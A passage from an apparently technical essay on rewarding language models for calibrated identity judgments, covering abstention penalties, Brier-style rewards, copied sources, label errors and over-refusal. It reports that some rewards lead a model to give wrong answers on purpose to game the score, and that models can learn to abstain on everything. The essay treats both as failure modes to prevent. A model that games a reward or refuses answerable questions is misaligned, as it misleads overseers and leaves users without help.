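| 90% | −1.1 | −3.5 | 0 | Abstain |
| 97.4% (David Jones) | +0.45 | −3.87 | 0 | Same |

Stating such penalties in a prompt is probably not enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested eleven then-leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models hardly ever abstained. The newer models tested on MHER abstained often, so this may have changed, or models may more easily detect that two names without context are not enough information.

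Training with penalties worked much better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with rewards of +1, 0 and −λ, varying the penalty λ. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and it abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

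That suggests a similar risk with the reward in the table. A model that is right 80% of the time and can't yet tell its good answers from its bad ones loses 3.2 points per answer on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 20). It would score better by always abstaining, but then it couldn't learn which answers were safe. Developers could start with a penalty of 1 and raise it gradually, but nobody seems to have tested this on identity judgments.

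### Rewarding an accurate probability

A second kind of reward avoids this trap because the model always gives a probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* has a model give an answer and its confidence q, and pays

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, so exaggerating confidence lowers the average reward. The researchers proved that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right, with its true probability.

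They tried this on a small Qwen model with questions that required information from two paragraphs. Sometimes they removed one or both paragraphs, so the model had to judge how much evidence it had, as it would in the proposed identity test. The ECE fell from 0.37 with ordinary training to 0.03, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1% instead of 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21, less than half the ordinarily trained model's error on those sets but much higher than 0.03. This suggests that calibration learned on general questions won't carry over fully to questions about identity, so training would need to include pairs of people and organizations.

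On unfamiliar questions, the model's probabilities for mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 100%. The hospital matcher can make the same mistake with two patients called Alice. Making a model divide 100% among the candidates and "none of these" would prevent this mistake.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that some rewards encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer and loses twice the squared error of its stated confidence. If its best answer is right 30% of the time and it states a confidence of 30%, it earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average. An absurd answer with a confidence of 0% earns 0. The squared error must therefore not count more than the point for a right answer. This problem shouldn't arise when the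 question is fixed, as in "What is the probability that these two texts concern one person?", because the model can't choose an easier question. It could arise when the model picks the name or writes its own biography.

Tan and colleagues also proved that adding up Kalai's penalties over many thresholds produces a reward for accurate probabilities, so the two approaches are closely related. A model that states a probability can be used with different thresholds, such as a higher one for a fraud conviction than for a job title. But in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, models trained for a particular penalty scored better at that penalty than a model that stated its confidence and then applied a threshold. When a single model was given the penalty in its prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for separately trained models. A developer might therefore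 train a separate, stricter model to check accusations.

### Copied pages

Ten websites that copy one agency report provide only one piece of independent evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a report concerns the lecturer, and it contains a detail that is five times as likely to appear if the report concerns the lecturer than if it concerns someone else. That detail raises the probability to 36%. A model that treated three copies of the report as independent would multiply the odds by 125 and reach 93%. Real systems can make this mistake. For example, *mimeo* removes duplicates only if they have the same web address, so it counts three copies on three sites as three sources.

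Exact copies may be less of a danger than they seem. When Han and colleagues showed models the same company record sixteen times, false matches fell slightly for five of the six open models. Reworded copies are harder to spot, and no published test seems to cover them. The identity test could include items that present a report once, then several times in different words. The model's probability should barely change between the two versions. Training could use the same items, with both matches and non-matches, so that a model would lose points for counting each copy as separate evidence. The model could learn to look for signs of copying, such as an agency credit or the same unusual mistake. Reports from two reporters who attended the same trial are also partly dependent, because both rely on what was said in court.

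### People with no record online

Most people leave little trace on the web, even if they work on something famous. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* asked 36 models about 80 of the people who wrote OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5. As a group, these people scored no better than invented people. A test built from public sources therefore leaves out most of the people whom a mistake could hurt. Also, if a search finds only one Daniel Reeve, he can look like the only one even when there are others.

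Name frequencies help with the second problem. If a hundred men are called Daniel Reeve and a report gives only the name, the chance that it concerns the one man with a web page is closer to 1% than 100%. The chance is somewhat higher if people with web pages are also more likely to be in the news. The hospital matcher takes its frequencies from birth and census records, which cover people whether or not anyone has written about them. A language model could look up the same figures.

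The first problem has no complete solution. Researchers could use documents about volunteers, but volunteers are not typical of everyone. They could also write realistic documents about invented people, which would provide exact labels and prevent the model from answering from memory. But invented court reports may mention birth dates more or less often than real ones, so a model could learn to give missing details too much or too little weight. Before relying on results from invented people, researchers would need to confirm that they agree with results from real people.

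### Wrong labels

Wrong labels matter most when the penalty for a wrong answer is high. Suppose a link is 97% likely to be right, but 2% of labels are wrong. The link would then be marked correct only about 95.1% of the time (0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.02). That is just below the 95.2% above which answering scores better than abstaining, so training would teach the model to abstain on links it should make.

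Using several annotators for each pair, as in Namesakes, should reduce the number of wrong labels. Researchers could also recheck every pair on which a confident model contradicts the label. They would also need to recheck a random sample of the other pairs, because correcting only the disagreements would make the model look better than it is. Registration numbers are more reliable than opinions, but they also contain mistakes. The results should include an estimate of the label error rate, since a test with 1% of its labels wrong cannot support a claim of 99.9% precision.

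### Too many refusals

A model could meet any limit on false matches by never linking anything. The penalty for a wrong "different" doesn't prevent this, because the model can still abstain without penalty. Users would then stop asking it about people, or turn to a less careful model.

The best safeguard against unnecessary abstention is to require the model to answer a minimum share of the pairs that contain ample evidence, such as a matching birth date and employer. A model that abstained on too many of these would fail, however few mistakes it made. Training can apply similar pressure. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for models that answer from documents, aims to discourage both unnecessary abstention and wrong answers. A model that abstains on identity can still help by describing what each document contains and explaining what would settle the question.

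### From test answers to ordinary text

The most serious objection is that a model might state sensible probabilities in a test but not use them when it writes. A user who asks for a biography doesn't ask how likely it is that two pages concern the same man. The required confidence stated in the prompts had little effect on the small models that Moon tested, so models don't automatically act on a threshold.

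To check for this, evaluators could ask the model in one conversation for the probability that two documents describe the same man, and in another for a short biography based on both documents. If the model gives a probability of 60% but its biography treats the two as one man without a hedge, that counts as an error even if they are the same man. The most informative figure would be how often the model writes such a biography for pairs it placed below the threshold.

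If the share is high, the reward has to apply to the biography itself. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that long answers need a more graded score than right or wrong. It would be better to score each implied link between two documents once, however many facts depend on it, than to give a point for every correctly attributed fact. With a point per fact, twenty safe facts about the lecturer's career would make up for one false accusation. A second model would have to find the links in the text, and its mistakes would add to the errors in the labels. None of this has been shown to work yet, so it is only a reasonable guess that a reward on probabilities will improve ordinary writing.

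### What the user would read

Once the model has a probability, it still has to choose its words. For Daniel Reeve, the tax lecturer, they might be:

| Probability that he is the convicted man | If a user asks whether he has a criminal record | In a general biography |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | "Yes. A court in Leeds convicted him of fraud in 2014. The court report and his university profile give the same birth date and former employer." | Mention the conviction and its source |
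| 30% | "I can't tell. A court in Leeds convicted an accountant named Daniel Reeve of fraud in 2014, but I found nothing that shows whether he is the lecturer. A birth date or an employment history could settle it." | Leave it out |
| 0.1% | "I found no sign of one. In 2014 a court in Leeds convicted a different Daniel Reeve, who was 25 years older." | Leave it out |

None of these replies includes a probability. Kalai and colleagues point out that exact probabilities can sound unnatural in conversation, and most users could do little with "30%". The reason for the doubt is more useful, because it lets users check the birth date themselves or notice that they already know the answer.
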